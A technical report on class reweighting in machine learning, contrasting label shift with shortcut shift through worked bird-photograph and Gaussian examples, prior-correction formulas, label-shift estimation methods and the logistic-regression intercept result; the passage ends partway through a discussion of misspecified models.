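# Class Reweighting Under Label Shift and Shortcut Shift

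## Two ways test data can differ from training data

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its developers fit it to training examples with known classes, then check it on separate test examples. The standard theory assumes that both sets come from the same distribution, but in practice they often do not. A class that was rare in training may be common in use. Or a feature that went along with a class in training, such as the background of a picture, may turn up just as often with another class. Class reweighting is a simple way to handle unequal class sizes by making each example of a rare class count for more during training. It also has a reputation as a simple defence against misleading features. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) calls it "a powerful baseline" for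 cases where nobody has labelled the misleading feature. Judging that reputation requires distinguishing between the two kinds of change.

### One set of bird photographs

Suppose a training set holds 1,000 photographs of birds, 800 of landbirds and 200 of waterbirds. Land is the background for 90% of the landbirds, and water for 90% of the waterbirds, which leaves 80 landbirds on water and only 20 waterbirds on land. This example is modelled on Waterbirds, a standard test dataset in this field, but uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, they put 95% of each kind of bird on the matching background.

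The test set could differ from the training set only in its mix of species. It might have 500 landbirds and 500 waterbirds, perhaps because the photographers went out in a season with more waterbirds, while 90% of each kind still appear on the matching background. Or the test set could differ only in its backgrounds, still with 800 landbirds and 200 waterbirds, but with half of each kind on land and half on water. Both changes can also happen together. The table gives the four possible test sets, with counts in the order landbirds on land, landbirds on water, waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land.

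| | Backgrounds as in training (90% match the species) | Backgrounds evened out (50% match the species) |
|---|---|---|
| Species as in training (80% landbirds) | No shift: 720, 80, 180, 20 | Shortcut shift only: 400, 400, 100, 100 |
| Species evened out (50% landbirds) | Label shift only: 450, 50, 450, 50 | Both shifts: 250, 250, 250, 250 |

Real datasets can also have either problem or both. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts twelve datasets by the problems they contain. It lists MIMICNotes, a set of clinical notes for predicting death, as having only unequal classes, and MetaShift, a set of cat and dog pictures, as having only misleading attributes. Waterbirds has both. However, the paper's definition of class imbalance assumes a test set with equal classes, and a dataset's actual test split may have unequal ones.

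### The same changes in symbols

Write y for the class and p(y) for the share of examples in each class. This is the label marginal, and in the training set above it is 80% landbirds and 20% waterbirds. Label shift is a change in p(y) between training and test while p(x|y), the distribution of inputs x within each class, stays fixed. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, express this as a factorisation. With q for the test distribution,

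q(x, y) = q(y) · p(x|y).

Their example is a pneumonia detector. Its training data contain 0.1% pneumonia cases, and by January it flags 5% of patients. More people are ill, but the illness looks the same on an X-ray. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, explains that label shift can be expected in diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms, so a disease can spread without changing the symptoms it produces. Label shift is also called "prior probability shift" or "target shift" (*Comments on Friedman's Method for Class Distribution Estimation*, 2024).

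A core feature is one whose relation to the class holds in both training and test data. Here it is the bird, including its bill, feet and plumage. A shortcut feature, written a, predicts the class in training but may not at test. Here it is the background. Much of the literature uses "spurious" instead of "shortcut". Shortcut shift is a change between training and test in p(a|y), the frequency of the shortcut feature within each class. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) study this shift in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, where p(a|y) can change arbitrarily at test while p(y) stays constant. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) apply the definition to text in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. In their example, the input is a biography, the class is the person's occupation, and the shortcut is gender, which names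 and pronouns indicate.

A group is the set of examples that share one class and one value of the shortcut feature, so two species and two backgrounds make four groups. Papers differ on which groups they call "minority" groups. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) uses the word for examples where the shortcut points to the wrong class, which here means landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, define minority groups by their size within each class. The two definitions give the same minority groups for the birds, but they can give different ones in a dataset where the shortcut is weak in one of the classes.

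With groups in hand, the whole distribution splits into three factors, in the form that Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, use:

p(x, a, y) = p(y) · p(a|y) · p(x|a, y).

The last factor, p(x|a, y), describes what the photographs within one group look like. Both kinds of shift are assumed to leave it unchanged, though a new camera or an unfamiliar species would violate that assumption. Label shift changes p(y), while shortcut shift changes p(a|y). Because p(x|y) is the sum over a of p(a|y) · p(x|a, y), a change in p(a|y) generally changes p(x|y) as well. Label shift is defined by p(x|y) staying fixed, so a method justified by that condition is no longer justified under shortcut shift.

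The first two factors can change independently. The four group shares add up to one, so three numbers determine them. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of the positive class and, for each class, how often the shortcut agrees with the label. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (Cheng, Maity and colleagues, 2025) allows all three numbers to change at once and recovers ordinary label shift as a special case.

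The definition of shortcut shift uses p(a|y) rather than p(y|a), which matters because p(y|a) can change when only the label marginal does. In the training set, 180 of the 260 photographs with a water background show waterbirds, or 69%. In the test set with label shift only, 450 of 500 do, or 90%. Water has become a better sign of a waterbird, even though the same fraction of each species appears against water as before.

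### Plain training and three ways to balance classes

Plain training picks the classifier f that minimises the average loss over the n training examples,

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i),

where the loss ℓ is a penalty for a bad prediction on example i. The literature calls this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Every photograph counts the same, so landbirds supply four fifths of the terms in the sum.

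Class reweighting gives the classes equal totals. One way to do it is with loss weights. With K classes and n_y examples in class y, multiply the loss of each example in class y by

w_y = n / (K n_y).

A landbird then gets the weight 1,000 / (2 × 800) = 0.625 and a waterbird gets 1,000 / (2 × 200) = 2.5. Each class has a total weight of 500, and the weights still average one, so the loss keeps roughly its old scale. The Python library scikit-learn computes these weights with the "balanced" option of *sklearn.utils.class_weight.compute_class_weight*. LaBonte and colleagues give the larger class a weight of 1 and the smaller class the ratio of the class sizes, here 4, so both weights are 1.6 times those from the formula. Multiplying both weights by the same constant does not change where the loss is lowest, but it can change the effective step size in training and the balance between the loss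 and any added penalty.

Instead of weighting the loss, we can change how often each example is sampled. We first pick a class at random, with equal probability for each class, and then pick a training example from that class. Each waterbird photograph is then drawn four times as often as each landbird photograph. LaBonte and colleagues note that this is equivalent to loss weighting in expectation.

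The remaining option, class subsetting, discards examples at random, once, before training starts, until every class is the size of the smallest. Here that means losing 600 of the 800 landbirds. The 400 photographs left would include, on average, 20 landbirds on water instead of 80. All three procedures produce the same proportions on average, but they differ in how often they show the network each photograph, which matters in long training runs.

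The names of these procedures can mislead anyone comparing results. Idrissi and colleagues use "reweighting" for what this report calls changing the sampling rates, and "subsampling" for what it calls subsetting. LaBonte and colleagues use "upsampling" for changing the sampling rates and "upweighting" for changing the loss weights, and they warn that the terms differ from paper to paper.

None of the three requires information about backgrounds. Group reweighting does, because it gives each group, rather than each class, the same total weight, so someone must first label the shortcut feature. In the bird example, a waterbird on land would get the weight 1,000 / (4 × 20) = 12.5. Class weights make the training set match the table's cell with label shift only, and group weights make it match the cell with both shifts. Weights can also change only how backgrounds are distributed within each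 species. Makar and colleagues weight each example by p(y) · p(a) / p(a, y), which makes the shortcut independent of the class and leaves p(y) unchanged. With the bird counts, 26% of each species would then appear against water, and landbirds would still make up 80% of the data.

### Three accuracies

Average accuracy is the share of test examples that the classifier gets right. It answers the question of how often the classifier will be right on data mixed in the same proportions as the test set. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on the separate classes, or in the wording of scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.balanced_accuracy_score*, the average of the recall on each class. It tells how well the classifier would do if the classes were equally common and everything within each class stayed as it is in the test set. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier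 does worst, and it answers how bad things get for any one combination of class and shortcut. Write acc(y, a) for the accuracy on one group and q for the test distribution. Then:

- accuracy on class y: acc(y) = Σ_a q(a|y) · acc(y, a)
- average accuracy: Σ_y q(y) · acc(y)
- balanced accuracy: (1/K) · Σ_y acc(y)
- worst-group accuracy: the smallest acc(y, a)

Some papers also report the unweighted mean of the group accuracies. Pan and colleagues call this adjusted accuracy, and it equals average accuracy on a test set where all groups are equally common.

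Suppose a classifier relies on the background and correctly classifies 99% of landbirds on land, 79% of landbirds on water, 92% of waterbirds on water and 50% of waterbirds on land. The scores below show how much its performance differs across the four test sets described earlier.

| Test set | Average accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 95.2% | 92.4% | 50% |
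| Label shift only | 92.4% | 92.4% | 50% |
| Shortcut shift only | 85.4% | 80.0% | 50% |
| Both shifts | 80.0% | 80.0% | 50% |

The classifier is the same in every row, but its average accuracy falls by 15 points. Label shift does not change its balanced accuracy, and this holds in general. Lipton and colleagues prove that when p(x|y) stays fixed, the rate at which a fixed classifier gives each answer within a class is the same before and after the shift. Neither shift changes worst-group accuracy, because it does not depend on how common the groups are. But worst-group accuracy is noisy when a group is small. With 20 waterbirds on land in a test set, one photograph changes that group's accuracy by five points, which is partly why Sagawa and colleagues split the birds in their test set evenly between the two backgrounds.

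A column headed "out-of-distribution accuracy" may hold any of these numbers, and even "average" needs checking. With plain training, Sagawa and colleagues report 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. They computed the average by weighting the test accuracy on each group by that group's share of the training set, so 97.3% describes performance on data with no shift, not the share of test photographs the network got right. Pan and colleagues instead evaluate on data with all groups equally common, and *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026), a study of models that label the parts of an image, also uses test splits balanced over the four groups. If the training classes were unequal, such a test changes the label marginal along with the shortcut.

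Whether a test set also has label shift can decide whether a method seems to help. For example, lowering the cut-off score above which the classifier from the table answers "waterbird", with no other change, makes it get more waterbirds right and fewer landbirds. It might then classify 96% of either species correctly on its matching background and 66% on the other. Average accuracy would rise from 80.0% to 81.0% on the test set with both shifts, but drop from 85.4% to 81.0% on the test set with shortcut shift only. Worst-group accuracy would rise by 16 points on both, even though the background affects the classifier's scores exactly as before. So a gain in "out-of-distribution accuracy" cannot count as evidence of less reliance on the shortcut until one has checked the test set's label marginal and ruled out a moved cut-off.

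## Theory: when class weights give the right classifier

If only the label marginal changes between training and test, so that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, the correct response is to move the decision threshold by the amount given by Bayes' rule. Reweighting the classes during training is another way to get the same classifier. Both methods depend on this assumption and require knowing the class frequencies at test time.

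### From Bayes' rule to class weights

A classifier makes the fewest errors if it picks, for each input x, the class with the highest posterior probability p(y|x), which is the probability of class y once x is known. For the training distribution, Bayes' rule gives

p_train(y|x) = p(x|y) · p_train(y) / p_train(x).

The test posterior has the same form, with p_test(y) and p_test(x) in place of the training versions. Under label shift p(x|y) is the same in both, so dividing one equation by the other cancels it and leaves

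p_test(y|x) = r(y) · p_train(y|x) · p_train(x) / p_test(x), where r(y) = p_test(y) / p_train(y).

The factor p_train(x) / p_test(x) is the same for every class, so it only rescales the probabilities. Since they must sum to one,

p_test(y|x) = r(y) · p_train(y|x) / Σ_k r(k) · p_train(k|x).

The formula multiplies each training posterior by the ratio of the class's new frequency to its old one, then renormalises. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, describe it as well known. One use they give is in case-control studies, where researchers recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease, then apply the resulting classifier to a population in which the disease is much rarer.

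The same ratio also works as a loss weight. Multiply the loss on each training example by r(y) and take the average over the training distribution:

E_train[r(y) · ℓ(f(x), y)] = Σ_y p_train(y) · r(y) · E[ℓ(f(x), y) | y] = Σ_y p_test(y) · E[ℓ(f(x), y) | y] = E_test[ℓ(f(x), y)].

The training frequencies cancel, leaving the expected loss, or risk, on the test distribution. *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) gives the same identity. The last step uses label shift again, because the average loss within a class is the same in training and test only if p(x|y) is the same too.

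If the K classes are equally common in the test set, p_test(y) = 1/K. The training share of class y is n_y / n, so r(y) = n / (K n_y), which is the inverse-frequency weight used in class reweighting. Inverse-frequency weights are therefore the right weights for a test set with balanced classes. For any other test class distribution, r(y) gives different weights.

### Shifting the scores after training

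Anyone who already has a trained network can make the correction without training it again. A network usually computes one score per class, called a logit and written f_y(x), and its class probabilities are proportional to exp(f_y(x)). Dividing a probability by p_train(y) is then the same as subtracting log p_train(y) from the score. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, propose training as usual and then predicting the class with the highest value of

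f_y(x) − log p_train(y).

The logarithm of a small share is a large negative number, so this adjustment raises the scores of rare classes the most. It is designed for test data with balanced classes. Other test class proportions also require adding log p_test(y), as *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) describes.

Menon and colleagues also build the adjustment into training. They add log p_train(y) to the scores inside the loss, so the network learns scores that need no correction afterwards, and adjusting them again would correct twice. For convex losses they expect the two versions to give the same classifier, but a neural network may reach a different minimum with each.

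Class weighting and logit adjustment belong to one family of losses. Each loss in the family assigns a positive number δ_y to each class, weights examples of class y by δ_y / p_train(y), and adds log(δ_y′ / δ_y) to the score of each wrong class y′ relative to the correct class y. Menon and colleagues prove that every such loss is consistent for the balanced error (one minus balanced accuracy), meaning that minimising the loss with unlimited data and a flexible enough model also minimises the balanced error. Setting every δ_y to 1 gives inverse-frequency weights, while setting δ_y to p_train(y) gives the logit-adjusted loss.

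Shifting scores after training requires the network's probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the inputs given a 70% probability of some class should belong to that class. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated, so Menon and colleagues let users multiply the log term by a constant τ and tune it. Tuning helps in practice but gives up some theoretical guarantees. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) shows that the version built into the loss is consistent only at τ = 1.

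### An example with two bell curves

Suppose each input is a single number. In the common class it follows a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, written N(−1, 1), and in the rare class it follows N(+1, 1). The common class makes up 90% of the training data and the rare class 10%. For these two curves, log p(x|rare) − log p(x|common) works out to 2x, so the log of the posterior odds in favour of the rare class is

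2x + log(0.10 / 0.90) = 2x − 2.20.

Given enough data, plain training finds the point where this is zero, x = 1.10. The resulting classifier predicts "rare" only above that point, which is slightly beyond the rare class's mean. It correctly classifies 98% of the common class but only 46% of the rare class, for a balanced accuracy of 72%.

Inverse-frequency weights are 0.56 for the common class and 5 for the rare one, a ratio of 9, which cancels the 9-to-1 imbalance. Subtracting log 0.90 from the common class's score and log 0.10 from the rare class's score has the same effect. With either method, the log odds become 2x and the threshold moves to 0, halfway between the two means. Accuracy is then 84% on each class, so balanced accuracy rises by 12 points. But if the test data are still split 90/10, average accuracy falls from 93% to 84%.

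The table adds a third threshold, 2.30, which is the best one when the rare class makes up only 1% of the test data.

| Threshold | Common class | Rare class | Average, test split 50/50 | Average, test split 90/10 | Average, test split 99/1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 (plain training) | 98.2% | 46.1% | 72.1% | 93.0% | 97.7% |
| 0 (balanced weights) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
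| 2.30 (weights for 1% rare) | over 99.9% | 9.7% | 54.8% | 90.9% | 99.0% |

On each test split, the threshold made for that split performs best. The curves overlap by the same amount in every row, so the differences in the table don't reflect how well the classifier separates the classes.

Menon and colleagues ran a two-dimensional version of this example, with a rare class at 5%. By the same arithmetic, the lowest possible balanced error in their set-up is about 8%, and the threshold that plain training targets gives about 18%. They fitted linear classifiers to 10,000 examples and repeated this 100 times. The adjusted loss came close to the lowest possible error, and its boundary nearly matched the ideal one.

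### What has to hold

The derivation assumes that p(x|y) is the same in training and test data and that the weights are based on the true test class frequencies. Every class in the test data must also appear in the training data, because r(y) would otherwise require dividing by zero. With a finite sample, there must also be enough examples of the rare class, and the weights must affect the trained model. The weights may have little effect on large networks that already fit every training example.

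Choosing weights for the wrong target frequencies can make a classifier perform badly. Suppose we train a classifier on the 90/10 data with balanced weights, and the rare class is a disease that only 1% of the people tested have. Among 10,000 people, the classifier at the balanced threshold flags 84 of the 100 who are ill, but also about 1,570 of the 9,900 who are healthy, so only about 5% of the people it flags have the disease. Its average accuracy is 84%, whereas labeling everyone healthy would give 99%.

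The balanced weights push the classifier in the wrong direction here. The disease is rarer at test than in training, so the formula gives ill people a weight of 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.1 and healthy people 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1. Balanced weights instead make each ill person count nine times as much as a healthy one. The balanced classifier also overestimates the probability of disease, giving 88% for someone with x = 1 when the true figure is 7%.

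Balanced weights can still be justified in such a case. If missing an ill person is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, then 0 is the threshold with the lowest expected loss. And someone with no idea of the test frequencies may value the flat row in the table, where accuracy is 84% whatever the mix. Saerens and colleagues mention this approach, the min-max criterion, which optimises for the least favourable class frequencies. Those frequencies are equal in this symmetrical example, but generally not when one class is harder to recognise than the other. In both cases the weights reflect a judgement about losses or risks and do not correct for a label shift that has happened.

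### Estimating the test frequencies

Often the test data have no labels, so nobody can count the classes directly. Counting the classifier's predictions does not work either, because the classifier makes mistakes. When 1% of people have the disease, for example, the plain threshold of 1.10 flags 2.2% of people.

Lipton and colleagues undo the mistakes by inverting a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. Under label shift those rates stay the same, and labelled data held out from training are enough to measure them. In the example the classifier flags 46.1% of ill people and 1.8% of healthy people. If π is the unknown share of ill people, then

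0.022 = 0.461 · π + 0.018 · (1 − π),

and solving for π gives 1%, after allowing for rounding. With K classes there are K equations of this kind. In matrix form, the vector of ratios r(y) equals C⁻¹μ, where C holds the joint frequencies of answers and true classes in the held-out data and μ holds the frequencies of the answers on the test data.

C must be invertible, which with two classes means that the classifier must predict "rare" at different rates for the two. The classifier need not be accurate or calibrated. The smaller the difference between these rates, the more the inversion magnifies sampling noise. Lipton and colleagues prove an error bound that grows as the smallest singular value of C shrinks. Even in an easy case, the estimate of 1% from 1,000 unlabelled people has a standard error of about one percentage point, so it can come out negative. Lipton and colleagues set negative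 weights to zero, because a negative weight would reward the model for errors. They then retrain the classifier with the estimated weights.

The other main method, which Saerens and colleagues introduced, is an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its final answers, and alternates between two steps:

1. Correct the posterior of every test example with the Bayes formula, using the current estimate of the test frequencies. The first estimate is the training frequencies.
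2. Average the corrected posteriors over the test set, and take the result as the new estimate.

The loop stops when the estimate stops changing. In the disease example, given plenty of data and exact posteriors, the first round takes the estimate from 10% to about 6.3%, and later rounds bring it down to 1%. The last round also gives every test example a corrected posterior, so the classifier doesn't need retraining.

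Saerens and colleagues tested both methods with a small neural network trained on artificial data, with 500 examples in each of two classes. When the first class made up 10% of the test data, EM estimated its share at 14.7%, and the confusion matrix method estimated 18.1%. Even with that error, the EM correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true frequencies would have given. On a real diabetes dataset where one class made up 20% of the test data, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.3%. When the frequencies had not changed, correcting lowered accuracy very slightly, so Saerens and colleagues recommend a statistical test for a shift before correcting. Lipton and colleagues give similar advice for when shifts are only occasional.

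EM also needs a calibrated classifier. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible, the estimate converges to the true class proportions. In the paper's example with two Gaussians and a miscalibrated classifier, the error is proportional to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift, so it grows as the correction becomes more important.

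*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) deals with this by first recalibrating the network on held-out data, with a separate correction for each class. EM then did better than the confusion-matrix methods on several image datasets, including eye scans for diabetic retinopathy. The paper also proves that the likelihood EM maximizes is concave, which removes Saerens and colleagues' worry that EM could get stuck at a local maximum. Garg and colleagues attribute EM's advantage to information that a confusion matrix drops, namely how sure the network was of the class it chose. In their experiments, EM's mean squared error was between a tenth and half that of the confusion-matrix methods.

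*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) presents a newer method that depends less on calibration. It counts how many of the network's most confident predictions fall in each class, then goes through the remaining examples from most to least confident, correcting each prediction and then updating the counts. The method was consistently more accurate than EM on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. But it assumes that the confident predictions are nearly all correct and make up most of the data, which would not hold for a weak classifier.

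### How many rare examples are enough

Class weights make each rare example count for more but add no new examples. With balanced weights, 100 rare examples among 1,000 carry half the total weight, so any oddities among those 100 also count for more. Lipton and colleagues point out that the biased result of unweighted training may sometimes be preferable to an unbiased but very noisy one. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) notes that even if the true p(x|y) is fixed, a few examples of a rare class may not represent its test examples well.

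Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, ask whether a cleverer method could make up for the shortage. Their measure is excess risk, the gap between a classifier's test error and the lowest error possible. The minimax excess risk is what remains when the best algorithm faces the data distribution that is hardest for it. For label shift they prove that, whatever the algorithm,

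minimax excess risk ≥ (1/600) · n_min^(−1/3),

where n_min is the number of training examples in the smaller class. The size of the larger class does not appear. The reason is that the best answer at a point x depends on which class has the higher density there. Unlimited examples of the larger class settle one of the two densities and leave the other as uncertain as before.

They also show that class subsetting, which they call undersampling, reaches this rate. After subsetting, their procedure divides the range of x into a number of bins proportional to n_min^(1/3) and takes a majority vote in each bin. Its excess risk is at most a constant times n_min^(−1/3). So discarding most of the larger class increases the worst-case excess risk by at most a constant factor, and halving the bound takes eight times as many examples from the rare class.

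The theorem assumes two classes that are equally common at test, a single input between 0 and 1, and nothing about the class densities except that they cannot change faster than a fixed rate. Real problems usually have more structure, and a method that uses it can do better. If both classes were known to be normal distributions with variance 1, for example, only their means would need to be estimated, and the excess risk would fall in proportion to 1/n_min. The theorem also describes only how fast excess risk falls with sample size, so it doesn't determine which method is best on a particular dataset. Chatterji and colleagues report that subsetting trails the best method by about three points on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 and by six on one of CIFAR-100.

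The dependence on rare examples also appears in neural networks. Chatterji and colleagues trained networks with weighted losses on 2,500 photographs of cats and 500 of dogs, holding out a fifth for validation, and tested them on equal numbers of each. Adding only dogs raised accuracy by about six points, while adding only cats gave little or no gain and sometimes lowered accuracy.

Theoretical guarantees also weaken as the rarest class shrinks. Cortes and colleagues bound how far the balanced error can be from its best value when the training loss is slightly above its own best value. For their generalised form of class weighting, the bound grows like 1/√p_min, where p_min is the share of the rarest class, and for generalised logit adjustment it grows at least like 1/p_min. If the rarest class shrinks from 10% of the data to 0.1%, the first bound becomes 10 times looser and the second at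 least 100 times. In their experiments the difference was small, with logit adjustment slightly ahead on common benchmarks and class weighting slightly ahead when the imbalance was extreme. According to *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025), plain training can fail when there are many input dimensions because noise from the common classes' examples comes to dominate the weights learned for the rare ones.

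### When the inputs within a class change

The correction and estimation methods all rely on p(x|y) staying fixed. To check this without test labels, Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the training inputs by the estimated r(y), then using a statistical test of whether the weighted inputs and the test inputs come from the same distribution. If label shift is a good description, any difference should be no larger than sampling error.

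Without such a check, an estimator can indicate a label shift that never happened. On data like the training set, the background-reliant bird classifier from the previous section predicts "waterbird" for 87.8% of waterbirds and 3.0% of landbirds. If only the backgrounds change, so that half of each class appears against water, the classifier predicts "waterbird" for 23.0% of all images. Inverting the old confusion matrix then gives an estimate of 23.6% waterbirds, although the true share is still 20%. Retraining with that estimate would correct for an increase in waterbirds that did not occur and would not address the change in backgrounds.

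*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method by using groups instead of classes as labels, training a network to predict the class and the shortcut feature together. Since p(x|a, y) stays fixed when the backgrounds change, label shift holds for the groups even though it fails for the classes. The Bayes correction and the EM algorithm then apply as before, with group frequencies in place of class frequencies. Like group reweighting, this approach requires labels for the shortcut feature in the training data.

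## Theory: why class weights leave the shortcut in place

Class weights cannot correct a change in how often the shortcut appears within a class. Every example of a class gets the same weight, whatever its shortcut value, so the mix of shortcut values within the class does not change. With enough data and a flexible enough model, class reweighting gives the same classifier as plain training, except with a different decision threshold. Removing the shortcut requires weights that depend jointly on the class and the shortcut value.

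### What stays the same

Suppose each example of class y gets the weight w_y. The group with shortcut value a and class y then has this share of the total weight:

p_w(a, y) = w_y · p(a, y) / Z,

where Z is the average weight over the training set. The share of the whole class is p_w(y) = w_y · p(y) / Z. Dividing the group's share by the class's share cancels both w_y and Z:

p_w(a|y) = p(a, y) / p(y) = p(a|y).

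In the bird training set, 90% of waterbirds appear on water before weighting, and 90% do after it.

The odds ratio between shortcut and class doesn't change either. In the unweighted data, the odds that a photograph shows a waterbird are 180 to 80 on water and 20 to 720 on land, so they are 81 times as high on water. Class weights change these odds to 450 to 50 and 50 to 450, and the ratio is still 81. The weights multiply the odds on both backgrounds by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Breslow, Robins and Wellner (2000), in *On the Semi-Parametric Efficiency of Logistic Regression under Case-Control Sampling*, call this a well-known property and trace it to a 1951 paper by Jerome Cornfield.

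Class weighting does change other measures of association. The correlation coefficient between background and species rises from 0.73 to 0.80, because it depends on how common the classes are. As under label shift, the share of waterbirds among photographs with water rises from 69% to 90%, while the share of landbirds among those with land falls from 97% to 90%. Someone who looked at only one background could therefore conclude that class weighting had strengthened the shortcut (on water) or weakened it (on land).

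### Three terms in a prediction

To see what this means for a trained classifier, we can split its prediction into parts. Yang and colleagues assume that the core features and the shortcut together describe an input completely, and use Bayes' rule to write

p(y|x) = [p(x_core|y) / p(x_core)] · [p(a|y, x_core) / p(a|x_core)] · p(y).

In their scheme, unequal classes bias the last factor and spurious correlations bias the middle one. With two classes, numbered 1 and 0, dividing p(1|x) by p(0|x) removes the denominators. Taking logarithms gives the log-odds as a sum:

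log [p(1|x) / p(0|x)] = log [p(x_core|1) / p(x_core|0)] + log [p(a|1, x_core) / p(a|0, x_core)] + log [p(1) / p(0)].

These are the core term, the shortcut term and the prior term. If the core features and the shortcut are independent within each class, the shortcut term is log [p(a|1) / p(a|0)]. Class weights add log(w_1 / w_0) to the sum, which can cancel the prior term but leaves the other two unchanged.

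The log-odds form is also cleaner than the product, where the factor p(x_core|y) / p(x_core) changes with p(y) because its denominator is an average over the classes. *Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025) makes the related point that even a classifier that uses only core features needs a new prior term under label shift, because p(x_core|y) stays fixed but p(y|x_core) does not.

### An example where class weights change no decision

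Suppose 75% of the training examples belong to a common class and 25% to a rare one. A binary shortcut agrees with the class 95% of the time in each class, and a binary core feature agrees with it 80% of the time. The two features are independent given the class. Matton and colleagues build some of their training sets in much the same way. They multiply the size of each class by a chosen p(a|y) to get the number of examples in each group. In one setting, men make up 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals.

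The shortcut contributes log(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 to the log-odds, for or against the common class. The core feature contributes log(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39, and the prior always adds log(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10 in favour of the common class. Balanced class weights set the prior term to zero.

| Shortcut points to | Core feature points to | Log-odds of the common class, plain training | Log-odds with class weights | Decision in both cases |
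|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | 5.43 | 4.33 | Common |
| Common | Rare | 2.66 | 1.56 | Common |
| Rare | Common | −0.46 | −1.56 | Rare |
| Rare | Rare | −3.23 | −4.33 | Rare |

The classifier follows the shortcut in every row, with or without class weights. On data like the training set, it is right 95% of the time. If the shortcut becomes uninformative, agreeing with the class only half the time, the classifier's accuracy falls to 50%, whereas a classifier that used only the core feature would get 80%. In the two groups where the shortcut is misleading, accuracy is 0% both before and after weighting.

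In this example, class weights can change decisions once the class ratio exceeds 4.75 to 1, because the prior term is then larger than the gap of 1.56 between the shortcut and core terms. With a 90/10 split, for example, plain training predicts "rare" only if both features point to the rare class. Class weights remove the prior term, so the classifier again follows the shortcut everywhere. Its balanced accuracy on data like the training set rises from 87.5% to 95%, as it should under label shift. But once the shortcut is uninformative, balanced accuracy is 65% with plain training and only 50% with class weights, because the large prior term had prevented some of the predictions that relied on the shortcut.

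### The intercept result in statistics

Statisticians have known a version of this result for decades. In logistic regression, the log-odds are a linear function of the inputs, α + β·x, with intercept α and slopes β. The example above has this form. If we code each feature as +1 when it points to the common class and −1 otherwise, the intercept is 1.10 and the slopes are 2.94 for the shortcut and 1.39 for the core feature.

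Now suppose we keep each example of class y with probability s_y and discard the rest. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, show with Bayes' rule that

log-odds in the sample = log-odds in the population + log(s_1 / s_0).

The added constant does not depend on x, so if the logistic model is correct, sampling by class changes the intercept but none of the slopes. Loss weights have the same effect, with w_y in place of s_y.

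In epidemiology this is a reason to use case-control studies. Researchers want the slopes, which measure how each risk factor relates to the disease, and they can estimate them without knowing how common the disease is. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, showed that they can fit an ordinary logistic regression to case-control data as though they had followed a random group of people over time, and still get the right odds ratios and standard errors. J. A. Anderson had proved in 1972 that the estimates were valid for discrete inputs, and Breslow and colleagues credit Prentice and Pyke with extending the result to inputs of any kind. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) cites a 2001 result by Kagan that the logistic model is the only one with this property.

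King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, brought the method to political science. One of their datasets has 303,814 observations, each a pair of countries in one year, and only 1,042 of the pairs were at war. A researcher could keep all the wars and an equal number of peaceful pairs, fit a logistic regression, and then correct the intercept by subtracting

log [((1 − τ) / τ) · (ȳ / (1 − ȳ))],

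where τ is the share of wars in the population and ȳ is the share in the sample. Here the correction is 5.67. It would save nearly all the work of collecting data on peaceful pairs, without biasing the estimated slopes. For someone who hopes that balancing will weaken a shortcut, the same result is bad news, since the weight on the shortcut is one of those slopes.

### When the model is wrong

The slopes can change if the model is misspecified, meaning that no choice of intercept and slopes matches the true log-odds. Fithian and Hastie invent an example in which a tenth of the population has a family history of a rare disease and half of all people eat oatmeal. Oatmeal lowers the log-odds of disease from −5 to −10 in people without a family history, but raises them from −4 to −1 in people with one. A logistic regression with one slope for oatmeal and one for family history cannot represent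 both effects.

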